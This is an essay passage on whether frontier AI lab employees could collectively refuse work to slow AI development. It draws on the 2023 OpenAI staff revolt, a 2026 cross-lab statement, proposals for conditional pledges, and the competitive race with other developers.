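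OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of its employees in November 2023, but it could not have replaced 97 per cent of them at once, and this gave them power as a group. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within days.

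The 2023 threat by most of OpenAI's staff to quit is a poor precedent for a refusal to build AI. In their letter, the signatories threatened to move to Microsoft and said it had promised jobs for all of them, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). If they had gone, the same people would have continued similar work for a richer employer. The move might have delayed that work by some months, or longer if the team had split up, but it was not meant to slow AI down.

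The employees also had a financial interest in signing. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that the sale would almost certainly not happen without Altman. Shontell also understood that one of the company's investors had helped draft the letter. People who stopped work over safety would instead be giving up money, as Coxon did, and their company's investors would oppose them.

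No one found out whether the staff would have left. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that a former employee later called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and that others said they had felt pressure to sign. The demand was also unusually easy to meet, because a handful of directors at one company could grant it immediately. Slowing AI would take agreement among several companies, and probably governments.

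Lab employees have since acted together across companies, but with much less personal sacrifice. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Nolan reports that experts think no company can credibly do so alone. This is the replaceability argument applied to companies instead of people. The signatories were also a minority of lab employees, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ more than 9,000 people.

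*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a coordinated work stoppage. The first step is to survey lab employees on whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge. Signatories might promise, for example, to stop work only once a certain number of colleagues at every major lab had promised the same. That would address the main weakness of refusing alone, because nobody would have to give up a job until enough people had signed to make a difference.

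A stoppage would still have to include the people who don't want to stop. Carlsmith argues that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a cautious lab can't assume that others will match its restraint. If everyone at the American labs stopped, Chinese developers, who have trailed by about seven months on average, would eventually take the lead. The delay would be longer than seven months if they could no longer copy American models, but it would be permanent only if they stopped too.

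The power to refuse may also be temporary. A May 2026 article in Obsolete told lab employees that they were for now "an irreplaceable part" of training more capable models, but would lose this leverage if they automated their own work. OpenAI could not have operated without its staff in 2023, but a lab whose AI agents did most of the research might be able to carry on after losing nearly all of its researchers.
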